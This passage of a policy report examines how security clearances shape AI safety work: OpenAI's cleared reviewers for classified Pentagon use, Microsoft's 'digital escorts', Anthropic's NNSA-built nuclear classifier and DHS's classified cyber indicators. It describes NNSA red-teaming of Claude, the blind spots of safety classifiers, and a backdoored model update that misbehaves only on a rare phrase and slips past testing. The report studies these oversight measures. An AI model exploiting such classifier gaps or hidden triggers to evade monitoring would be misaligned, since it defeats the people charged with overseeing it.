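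If the government had limited the same models to people with clearances, it would have excluded every green-card holder, including Anthropic's Andrej Karpathy. The order exempted him because green-card holders count as "US persons" under export law, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* notes.

### What a small cadre costs the company

A small group of cleared reviewers can fall behind quickly. The Pentagon's unclassified AI platform handled tens of millions of requests in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop. Suppose classified use of OpenAI's models comes to two million requests over the same period, or about 13,000 a day. If classifiers flag 1% of them and each takes ten minutes to check, OpenAI needs about three reviewers. If they flag 5%, it needs fourteen, not counting cover for days off or time to investigate difficult cases. A company short of reviewers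 will be tempted to make the classifiers less sensitive, and uncleared colleagues would struggle to tell whether it had gone too far.

Losing one person can leave a gap for months. *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a post on a jobs-board blog, offers a guess that most cleared vacancies go to people who already have clearances, but this may not hold for AI safety specialists. Most US experts in AI security work outside government, and the existing routes for clearing them are too slow for a crisis, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). Eight companies are deploying on the same networks, so OpenAI may also have to compete with its rivals for the few people who qualify.

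The work also has professional drawbacks for the reviewers. They spend part of the week in a secure room without their normal tools, while colleagues outside try out new models and methods. People with access to SCI must submit writing that touches on it for government review before they publish. Researchers who built their reputations by publishing papers may prefer not to join.

Decisions are harder still for OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon violates it, but someone must decide that a violation has happened and is serious enough. A chief executive with a clearance may not have a need-to-know for the operation in question, and directors whom the board has formally excluded from classified information may not see the evidence at all. A cleared researcher might be able to tell the directors only that she recommends ending the contract and cannot explain why,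 leaving them to choose between her word and the Pentagon's.

She could take the matter to an inspector general or to the responsible committees in Congress, but that would not help the board decide. OpenAI could prepare by getting a few directors cleared and by agreeing with the Pentagon on what an unclassified report of a breach may contain, such as which red line the military crossed, how often, and whether it has stopped. Even then, the government would decide how much the company could reveal about the government's own conduct.

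### Clearing the whole lab

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted security clearances for research staff generally, not just a small cadre. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that AI would soon be decisive for military power and that the labs were failing to protect their models and research ideas from Chinese spies. He also called for extreme vetting and constant monitoring of research staff, and wanted them all to work from SCIFs. He thought private companies could not reach this level of security without the government.

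Clearing a lab's engineers and researchers would have considerable advantages. The people who repair a safeguard could see the secret behind it, so nobody would have to invent harmless examples or give unexplained instructions. A warning about a new attack could go straight to the engineer who knows the system. Researchers who know the lab's most valuable ideas would undergo the same checks as people who handle government secrets. The lab would lose talented foreigners, but hiring the best researchers in the world does the United States less good if a rival can steal their work. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, share the premise that lab security is a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

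The current limit on the number of clearances rules this out. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a newsletter-style page and not a strong source, puts Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000. The table assumes that the government lifts the limit, that a lab of this size has 2,000 research and engineering staff, that either 30% or 50% of them are not citizens, and that 10% of the citizens refuse to apply or do not get a clearance.

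| | 30% non-citizens | 50% non-citizens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research and engineering staff | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Not eligible | 600 | 1,000 |
| Citizens who refuse or fail | 140 | 100 |
| **Staff with clearances** | **1,260** | **900** |
| Total waiting time at 243 days each | 839 years | 599 years |

The long wait for clearances would matter less if people kept doing their ordinary work until their clearances came through. DCSA could probably handle the extra investigations, since even 1,260 new cases would add less than 1% to the 142,800 Top Secret investigations Overbaugh reports for fiscal 2025. At 100 square feet per person and the prices in the previous section, secure space for the cleared staff would cost about $30 million to $130 million, which a leading lab can afford.

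The citizenship rule is a much bigger obstacle. The lab would have to do without 740 to 1,100 of its 2,000 technical staff, or keep them away from its most important work. If only 15% were non-citizens, it would still lose 470. Foreign staff could become citizens, but that usually takes five years after they get a green card, and people from China and India can wait many years for the card. Staff who left would take their knowledge with them, and Just Security names China as the principal alternative destination for AI researchers. A rule meant to keep ideas from China could therefore lead some of the people who know them to move there.

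The government could widen the exception for foreigners. It has relied on them for secret work before, including many European émigrés on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Opponents of a wider exception would point to Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist on the project who spied for the Soviet Union.

Even if everyone at the lab had a clearance, need-to-know rules would still limit what colleagues could share with each other. The Pentagon would not brief 1,000 people on an operation just because they worked for the same company.

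### Vetting people without clearing them

Just Security argues for checking AI lab employees according to the damage they could do, without putting them all through the clearance system. Defence contractors and chip makers already use technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may use export-controlled technology and on what conditions. An AI lab with such a plan would check most employees only for immigration status and against government watch lists. It would look more closely at people who use unreleased models or test them for weapons risks. It would reserve the most rigorous checks, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, for the few who could copy model weights or disable safeguards.

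The closer checks would cover a person's conduct and connections as well as nationality. US arms-export rules already include a similar test for some transfers, which covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties. A Chinese researcher who had cut most of her links with China could then be rated a lower risk than an American with undisclosed business there.

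State law complicates vetting. A California employer that commissions certain outside background reports must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and tell the candidate that she may request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Under the presidential memo of June 2026, agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. Neither the lab nor the employee could then examine the judgement they were relying on.

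Under the arms-export rules, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects that labs would have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests.

Critics think vetting Chinese nationals cannot work at all. The Washington Times (2026) reports on a letter that opposed giving Chinese nationals access to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Its writers argued that screeners could not tell which scientists were affiliated with the Communist Party, and that Beijing could compel even scientists without government ties to hand over what they had learned. This objection is serious because an honest employee can pass every check and receive a threat against her parents a year later. But the same could happen to a US citizen with parents in China. Limiting how much any one person can copy would help in both cases.

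Risk-based vetting suits the protection of a company's own research better than clearances do, because it does not force the company to give up most of its foreign staff. But it would do little for OpenAI's reviewers, who still need clearances to open a classified log. OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives it a reason to request clearances for them. It could negotiate for enough clearances to cover absences and departures, and apply at least eight months before it needs them.

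## Microsoft's digital escorts: access rights without technical skill

OpenAI's cleared engineers will sometimes need a repair that only an uncleared colleague knows how to make. Microsoft had a similar problem when it began running cloud services for the Pentagon about a decade ago. Many of the engineers who understood its cloud lived abroad, and Pentagon rules barred them from military systems, so Microsoft used US-based go-betweens called "digital escorts". In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that engineers in China and elsewhere had been maintaining Defense Department systems by passing instructions to these escorts. The escorts were allowed to enter the commands but often lacked the skill to judge them.

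The data were sensitive but unclassified. They fell under the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which include material that directly supports military operations. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, also said the escorts worked in "select unclassified environments". The escorts were US citizens with security clearances, and one contractor's job advert asked for a Secret clearance, although unclassified data do not require one. A separate Pentagon rule excluded the foreign engineers by restricting work on such data to US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents.

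### Why Microsoft used escorts

Microsoft had large operations in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, the manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the Pentagon raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Crowley thought the extra labour would make the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and called escorts "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea, said using escorts also let Microsoft "go to market faster".

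Crowley argued that the government was already relying on foreign engineers without knowing it. He once pressed a federal official about another supplier's product, and the official could not be certain that only US citizens had worked on it. This is a fair point, but the government can test a finished product before installing it, while a command can change a live military system as soon as the escort enters it.

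The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal technical standards, had already recommended escorts for on-site maintenance in places such as restricted offices. Under its guidelines, technicians who are foreign or lack clearances need an escort who is cleared and "technically qualified". In an office, even an escort with modest skills can see which machine a technician opens and whether he plugs anything into it, but supervising typed commands requires much more knowledge.

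### One request, step by step

Suppose a firewall is blocking a legitimate monitoring tool. An engineer in China files a ticket to take on the work. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket, and the two meet on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly describes the job and sends the commands, which the escort copies and pastes into the federal cloud. Microsoft says it also has an internal review called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States considers whether a request is safe, but it declined to explain how the review works.

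The check fails when the escort has to decide whether to paste the commands. The new firewall rule will let a certain internet address connect to the network. She can read the address, but she does not know whether it belongs to Microsoft or whether the monitoring tool needs that kind of access, so she could not tell if the command was letting in a hacker.

Longer jobs are riskier because the engineer may supply a whole script. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that if someone ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". But he said such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

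Erickson saw the escorts' main job as stopping engineers from viewing passwords, customer data and personal information. An escort who suspected an attack would end the session and file a report. These safeguards are useful, but an engineer cannot diagnose a fault without learning something about the system. People involved in the work said that foreign engineers learned detailed information about the federal cloud that hackers could exploit. That information could have helped a foreign intelligence service plan an attack, even if the escort never entered a harmful command.

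### Pay, skills and numbers

In January 2025 Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, advertised for an escort at a starting wage of $18 an hour, or about $37,000 a year for full-time work. The main requirement was a valid Secret clearance, and the advert listed specific technical skills as "highly preferred" and "nice to have". Some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience. An escort who worked for Insight Global told ProPublica that people got the jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers".

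Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. At least one other firm, ASM Research, employed escorts, so the total number was higher.

The central criticism is hard to dismiss because even Erickson, who defends the system, concedes that escorts could miss a malicious script. The escort who described the skills gap was anonymous, and Insight Global says it evaluates candidates' technical abilities and trains them. But training could not easily have closed the gap, because the jobs ranged from changing firewalls to installing software updates and reading logs, and the escort said nobody could learn enough about all of them.

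Microsoft could probably have afforded more skilled escorts. Replacing Insight Global's 50 escorts with engineers earning $200,000 each would have raised annual pay from about $1.9 million to $10 million. ProPublica reports that Microsoft's federal cloud business is worth billions. Microsoft might have had more trouble finding 50 good engineers who held clearances and were willing to spend their days watching other people work.

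### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft says its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that automated code reviews and other monitoring provided further protection. Nair adds that audit logs of system activity could reveal problems, and considers the remaining risk "minimal".

Logs mostly help after someone has entered the command. Erickson said an escort does not prevent a foreign developer from doing bad things but provides "a recording and a witness". The anonymous escort was sure somebody would eventually catch a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether they would catch it before it did damage. A recording is also a weaker deterrent when the engineer lives in China, where US police cannot arrest him and his own government may have ordered the attack. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, said Chinese citizens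 would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces.

ProPublica did not identify any attack through an escort and acknowledges that one would be hard to detect. The case is therefore evidence of a weak control, but we do not know whether anyone exploited it. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the NSA, said that as a spy he would have seen the arrangement as a route to "extremely valuable access".

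Microsoft also says that it told the government about the escorts, which seems true only in a narrow sense. ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon, and the plan did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the plan's account of escorted access vague and notes that it did not say some escorts worked for outside contractors. The officials who approved the plan could have known that Microsoft used escorts without knowing whom they escorted. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said he "probably should have known".

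The government also missed a direct warning. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a software developer who had worked briefly for Insight Global, complained to a Pentagon hotline and several members of Congress. DISA's inspector general took sworn testimony from him, interviewed three other people, then closed the case and referred it to management. Microsoft kept using engineers in China for almost another year.

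### What the Pentagon and Congress changed

Microsoft said in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud. ExecutiveGov reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of cloud services across the department. According to the Department of War, he later sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and required an outside audit of the escort program at no cost to taxpayers. The department says he also told Pentagon experts to investigate whether anyone in the program had tampered with the cloud's code. When ProPublica asked in December how these inquiries were going, the Pentagon did not respond.

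According to ProPublica, Hegseth had written that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access Pentagon systems, but the contractor rules the department issued in September 2025 still allow escorted work by people from "non-adversarial countries". The escort must now be technically qualified in the particular code, system or technology involved. The cloud provider must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

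The qualification rule addresses the central weakness if the Pentagon enforces it. A general IT certificate would not help an escort much with a database script, so companies may need several kinds of escort, each of which will cost more than $18 an hour.

Congress then put restrictions into the annual defence policy act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). ProPublica reports that the act requires Hegseth to prohibit people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from directly or indirectly accessing the Pentagon's cloud. It also requires him to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026 and annually for three years after that.

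Accounts differ on whether the ban is based on location or citizenship. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it covers people located in certain countries. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, says it covers citizens of those countries, even if a US citizen supervises them. GovWin IQ's description closely matches an earlier proposal, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), so it may reflect wording that Congress later changed.

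AI companies now run models on the Pentagon's cloud, and whether the ban is based on location or citizenship affects who can maintain them. A Chinese citizen with a green card who works in San Francisco could help maintain a model there under a location-based ban, but not under a citizenship-based one. Stefanik's proposal would also have counted learning about a system's configuration, security controls or performance as indirect access. If the enacted ban is that broad, that employee might not be allowed to see even a detailed fault report. A company with Chinese staff should check the final text before deciding who may work on a Pentagon deployment.

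The new restrictions apply only to the Pentagon. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, a cloud service for other parts of the government, and would not say whether it would continue to use escorts.

### What an AI company should do differently

Splitting access and expertise between two people provides control only if the person with access can judge the other's work. An AI company may be tempted to overlook this, because a former soldier who already holds a clearance could start months before its own engineers get theirs. If it hires him mainly to enter commands, it complies with the access rules but has nobody on the secure network who can recognise a bad change.

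A cleared employee on a classified network has a harder job than the escorts did, because an uncleared engineer cannot talk him through a repair on Teams. AI updates can also be harder to check than scripts. A skilled programmer can read a script line by line, and a coding model approved for the secure network could help a less skilled one. But if the update is a new set of model weights, no engineer can tell whether it is safe by reading billions of numbers. The employee has to run the old and new versions on the same requests and investigate where their answers differ. This may still miss a model that misbehaves only when a request contains a rare phrase. He therefore needs to be good at designing tests, and the company should give him time to run them before the update goes live.

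The comparison with Microsoft works less well for a cleared cadre that receives secret warnings. The escorts' job was to keep outsiders from seeing or damaging data. The cadre would have to tell uncleared colleagues what to build, usually through a sanitised version of what it had learned. The company already trusts those colleagues with its own systems, so misunderstanding is a bigger worry than sabotage.

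Suppose a cleared employee reads a classified warning that a foreign service can break into a particular network card through its remote-management port. She isn't allowed to name the port, so she asks the uncleared engineers to isolate every server that uses the card. They block the servers' ordinary internet traffic but leave the management port open. The engineers know the network better than she does and have done what she asked, but the attack still works. If she understands the network well, she can ask for a wider change that happens to cover the port, or test the result herself. Otherwise, her colleagues are unlikely to discover the mistake, because they can't read the warning.

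## Anthropic's nuclear classifier: a safeguard built from secret knowledge

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's staff had built it without seeing the weapons secrets that determine which conversations are dangerous. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, knew those secrets and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that uncleared engineers could read.

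### A year of secret testing

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with that model in 2025. Testing began in April 2024 with an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff red-teamed the model by trying to get it to help someone build a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first frontier model to be tested in one. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

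The testing had to be secret because a tester who knows real weapon designs can reveal them through her questions. To test whether Claude can spot the flaw in a design, she has to describe the design. Doing so on Anthropic's ordinary servers would be a spillage. Her grades for Claude's answers are sensitive too, because anyone who reads that the third suggestion was correct learns which suggestion works.

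Anthropic therefore learns little about how its models did. NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic publishes none of NNSA's results and runs no nuclear tests of its own. It publishes much more about its biology tests. The same system card reports that people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on a task about planning to acquire a biological weapon, against 25% for people with only basic internet resources. Outsiders can ask whether the groups of eight to ten people were too small or whether the scoring was fair, but they can't examine the nuclear results this way.

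### Building the classifier

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of what Anthropic calls nuclear risk indicators, meant to distinguish possible weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's announcement gives no examples, but an indicator might be a combination of topics that a reactor engineer would have little reason to ask about together. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. By contrast, internet providers that use classified attack indicators to defend customers need cleared staff to handle them.

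Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign. To test it, they took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some innocent. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

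The synthetic prompts helped Anthropic and NNSA work around limits on what each could share. NNSA could write the most realistic harmful questions but had to keep some of what it knew classified. Anthropic's user conversations contained the most realistic innocent questions, but the company had to protect its users' data. The synthetic prompts contained neither classified information nor private conversations. Anthropic found the limits on sharing harder to deal with than the engineering.

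But prompts based on shareable examples can cover only the dangers that NNSA was willing to describe. They also tend to be tidier than real conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic data consisted of "clear examples" of harmful and benign exchanges.

### What the test figures mean

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones by mistake. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

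About 73% of the prompts in the test were harmful. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts it missed. These made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so the harmful share was 3.8 divided by 5.2.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If it used exactly 300, about 219 were harmful and only about 81 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

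The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.7%. A classifier with that rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 81 benign prompts. The 3.7% figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the plausible upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by n after n trials with no errors. By a similar calculation, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

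Both ranges apply only if future prompts resemble the ones in the test. The figures could also overstate the classifier's performance if Anthropic used the same prompts to improve it and to score it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes the synthetic prompts as material for both training and testing. Developers normally reserve some prompts for a final test, but Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether it had done so.

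### False alarms in real conversations

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but almost nobody who talks to Claude about nuclear topics is trying to build a bomb. The false-positive rate therefore matters much more in practice than in the test.

Suppose a million conversations touch on nuclear topics and 100 of them are harmful. If the classifier performs as well as it did in the test, it catches about 95 of the 100. The table shows how many innocent conversations it also flags at three false-positive rates consistent with the test result.

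| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 0.3% |

Anthropic therefore can't learn from the test whether its reviewers would have to look through 1,000 innocent conversations or 37,000. The classifier would have to label about 3,000 benign prompts without a mistake for Anthropic to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic could produce most of these prompts easily, because it doesn't need secret information to write questions about power stations, cancer treatment or the Cuban missile crisis.

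When it announced the classifier, Anthropic was already using it to monitor part of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted conversations about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of them. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, used the extra context to identify these as harmless. Anthropic reports that the classifier "still performed well" but gives no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

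The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, since the red-teamers did not write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But unless they held clearances, they could only ask about dangers that uncleared people already knew of.

### Working from a list without the reasons

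Engineers can use a written list of indicators to measure how often the classifier catches each one, find the ones it handles badly and make the classifier fast enough for live conversations. They can also recognise many false alarms without a clearance, such as when the classifier flags a question about last night's airstrikes.

The engineers cannot tell what the list omits. For example, an ordinary industrial coating might solve a problem that has held up several countries' weapons programs. NNSA would want to know who was asking Claude about it, but might leave it off the list because including it would reveal its importance to everyone who read the list. The classifier would then ignore questions about the coating, and the test would not reveal the gap, because Anthropic based the test prompts on NNSA's shareable examples. The classifier could score 100% and still miss the most dangerous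 question. The 94.8% figure measures how well Anthropic put NNSA's guidance into practice, but uncleared staff cannot find out how much of the danger that guidance covers.

The engineers also have trouble extending the list to new cases. NNSA drew it up after testing models from 2024. Newer models can write and run software for hours, so a user might get help with a physics simulation without mentioning a weapon. The engineers know which topics NNSA listed but may not know why it chose them. Without those reasons, they have to guess which simulations the classifier should flag, unless NNSA updates the list.

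Engineers could try to work out the reasons for the indicators from textbooks, but the rules on Restricted Data make this legally awkward. CITP Blog's *AI "Born Secret"?*, from a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. An engineer who correctly works out the reason for an indicator could likewise produce a classified document that she isn't allowed to read.

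Disagreements about labels are harder still. Suppose Anthropic writes a test prompt about how a certain metal behaves under pressure and expects NNSA to label it benign, because a similar question appears in a textbook. NNSA labels it harmful and cannot explain why. Anthropic's engineer doesn't know whether NNSA has a secret reason or made a mistake. If she accepts every label, NNSA's mistakes go into the classifier, but if she rejects the ones that seem wrong, she may throw out the most valuable ones, because a label that depends on secret knowledge is likely to seem wrong to someone who lacks it.

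If NNSA labeled a hundred variations on the question as harmful or benign, she could see where the boundary lay. But those labels might also reveal the secret, or something close to it, to her and to anyone who stole the file. NNSA therefore has a reason to keep the classifier less precise than it could be.

If the disputed question comes from a real user, the engineer cannot simply forward the conversation to NNSA, because Anthropic has a duty to protect user data. She can write a synthetic version that keeps what seems important and changes the rest, but she may change the detail that would worry a weapons expert, because she doesn't know which one it is. NNSA would then call her version benign, and she would wrongly conclude that the original was too.

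NNSA could measure some of these gaps without revealing them. Its staff could run secret prompts through the classifier in a secure environment and give Anthropic two scores, one for dangers on the list and one for dangers NNSA had left off. If the scores were 95% and 60%, Anthropic would know the list was inadequate, though not how to improve it. It could make the classifier more sensitive and accept more false alarms. It could also ask the government to clear an engineer to read the missed prompts. The engineer would probably need a Q clearance and could tell colleagues only what NNSA approved. But she might find a broader rule that caught the missed prompts without revealing why it was needed.

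### Is the classifier worth having?

The main argument for NNSA's method is that it produced a working safeguard fairly quickly. The classifier was running on live conversations about 16 months after testing began, and Anthropic did not have to wait for the people who built it to get clearances. A classifier built by cleared staff from the full secrets might have been more accurate, but, like one retrained on the Pentagon's requests, it might have had to stay on a classified network, away from the ordinary servers where people use Claude.

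Some critics doubt that Claude needed a nuclear classifier. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater", according to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

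Phillips's design partly answers Khlaaf, because he had no access to secrets either, although building a working bomb takes much more than a design on paper. A model trained on much of the public internet might combine ordinary facts into something the government considers secret, and it might do this better as it improves at physics.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic and several of its rivals belong, spent 2025 discussing nuclear risks with outside experts. Its *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is obtaining suitable nuclear material, rather than knowledge. A chatbot cannot remove that obstacle, and biology lacks the same physical barriers, so a nuclear classifier is less urgent than a biological one.

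Even if Khlaaf is right about what Claude knows, Anthropic can use the classifier to see who is asking for help with a nuclear weapon. Someone who spends weeks asking is worth investigating even if all the answers are useless, and a person who can't get nuclear material today may have a better chance later. This is a reasonable case for a cheap filter, but not for a large research program.

NNSA could probably settle much of this argument, since it knows how Claude performed in its tests. As long as the results remain secret, outsiders have to take the need for the classifier largely on trust. They have some reason to be sceptical, because Anthropic is known for its concern about safety and benefits from announcing a nuclear safeguard whether or not its model is dangerous.

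### Whether other companies adopted it

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. A spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, but another company would also need the indicator list and, ideally, NNSA's help in checking the labels on its own test prompts. If every company used the same list, a question that got past one classifier because of a gap in the list would probably get past them all. Developers who let people download their models could not rely on the classifier, since users could run the model without it.

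The Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work, but names no other developer that has adopted the method. This is only weak evidence that no other developer has. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that the Forum releases material from its nuclear work only after expert review, because publications about AI and nuclear threats could themselves be dangerous. A company may also prefer not to tell users what its filters look for.

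Experts at the Forum's workshops warned that it was hard to make progress on nuclear risks without access to highly classified information. The Forum therefore focused its own research on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, which do not require knowledge of weapon designs. For example, an AI model might help an attacker piece together a plant's layout from scattered public documents.

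This only partly worked, because much of the information about a plant's defences and weaknesses is also sensitive or classified. AI developers still struggle to design realistic tests or decide how much risk is too much. The Forum now wants tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Companies could share these more easily than NNSA's tests, and the people who build them would understand the reasons behind them. But the tests would not cover the dangers that only NNSA knows about.

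### The 2026 dispute with the government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put the partnership at risk. O'Brien and Toropin report in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that on 27 February 2026 the Trump administration told every US agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order threatened NNSA's work more directly than the supply chain risk designation, which *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Arms Control Today, 2026) describes as applying to the Pentagon and its contractors.

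NNSA did not immediately announce an end to the partnership. A spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. NNSA cannot test Claude without using it, so a strict reading of the order would have stopped the testing.

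We do not know whether it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 still described the partnership as active, but it came out about three weeks before the order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, just after the six months ended, and its table of contents lists no section on nuclear risks. The omission could mean that NNSA had stopped testing by then. It could also reflect a change in Anthropic's own policy, because this card's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, while the Opus 4.6 card's also covered nuclear ones.

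*Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was recruiting analysts in July to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. A nuclear specialist could review flagged conversations and spot gaps that are obvious from public knowledge. But without a Q clearance and a need-to-know, she could not replace NNSA's checks.

The classifier could keep running if NNSA left, because it operates on Anthropic's systems and the company already has the list. But nobody with access to the secrets would check new labels or add indicators as the models improved. Anthropic could still count the conversations the classifier flagged, but it would be even harder to tell which dangerous ones the classifier had missed.

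## Enhanced Cybersecurity Services: companies defended with classified indicators

NNSA wrote its list of nuclear indicators so that Anthropic's uncleared engineers could read it. Under a program called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead gave classified indicators of cyberattacks to a few approved network providers, which used them to filter their customers' traffic. The customers never saw the indicators, so they did not need clearances or secure rooms. The program grew out of a Pentagon pilot for defence contractors, and DHS took it over in February 2013.

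### How the filtering worked

DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2013) defines an indicator as human-readable data that helps identify malicious activity. It can be an internet address, a domain name, details from an email header, a file or a distinctive string of characters. Whether an indicator is classified depends on its source. A security firm that finds a hostile domain while cleaning up a customer's network can publish the name, but the same name may be classified if a US spy copied it from a hacker's notes.

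DHS analysts checked each indicator, tested it for false alarms and sent it to the provider over a secure channel. The provider's cleared staff turned it into a signature, a pattern that software can look for automatically, and ran it in a secure environment. Customers could not see inside the provider's equipment, which either let traffic through or stopped it. They paid for protection and did not get a list of threats. *Detection and Prevention*, a web page from CISA, the DHS agency that later ran the program, describes the service as "not a threat feed".

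The program started with two filters, DNS sinkholing and email filtering. DNS sinkholing works on the lookups that computers make to turn a domain name into a numerical address. If malware on an employee's laptop looks up the domain that sends it instructions, the provider answers with the address of a safe server, so the instructions never arrive. The email filter quarantined messages with malicious attachments or links. DHS later added netflow analysis, which examines records of how much traffic passes between which computers. According to the trade site HSToday, it could raise alerts but not block anything.

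When a signature matched, the provider notified the customer under their commercial contract and "any applicable security requirements". The customer might learn when a laptop had tried to reach a hostile server, but not how anyone knew the server was hostile. With the customer's permission, the provider could also report the match to DHS, but only the time, the indicator and the customer's industry. This limit protected the customer's privacy but made it hard for DHS to find out what the attacker did next.

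A customer that keeps records of its own lookups could sometimes learn more than the alert contained. It can search for the lookup that returned the safe server's address, and that record includes the secret domain name. The sealed device can therefore protect the full list better than the entries that match. The customer still would not know how the government learned the name, which is usually the more valuable secret.

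A critical infrastructure company could also receive the indicators directly and use them only on its own network. DHS held these companies to the same security requirements as the providers, so an AI company that did this would need its own cleared staff and secure equipment.

### Few providers and few secrets

DHS's inspector general found in *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) that the program was growing slowly. In May 2014, 40 critical infrastructure organisations were taking part. In March, the customers had come from only three of the 16 sectors that the government counts as critical: defence, energy and communications. Only two providers were operating, and DHS had added none since it took over the program.

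Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or to protect their own networks, but most lacked the necessary security. DHS had finished accrediting only one provider. The whole process could take eight months, depending on how prepared the company was and how many staff DHS had available. DHS replied that interest had exceeded its expectations, that some of the information was Top Secret with SCI, and that it was bringing in more experts for the assessments.

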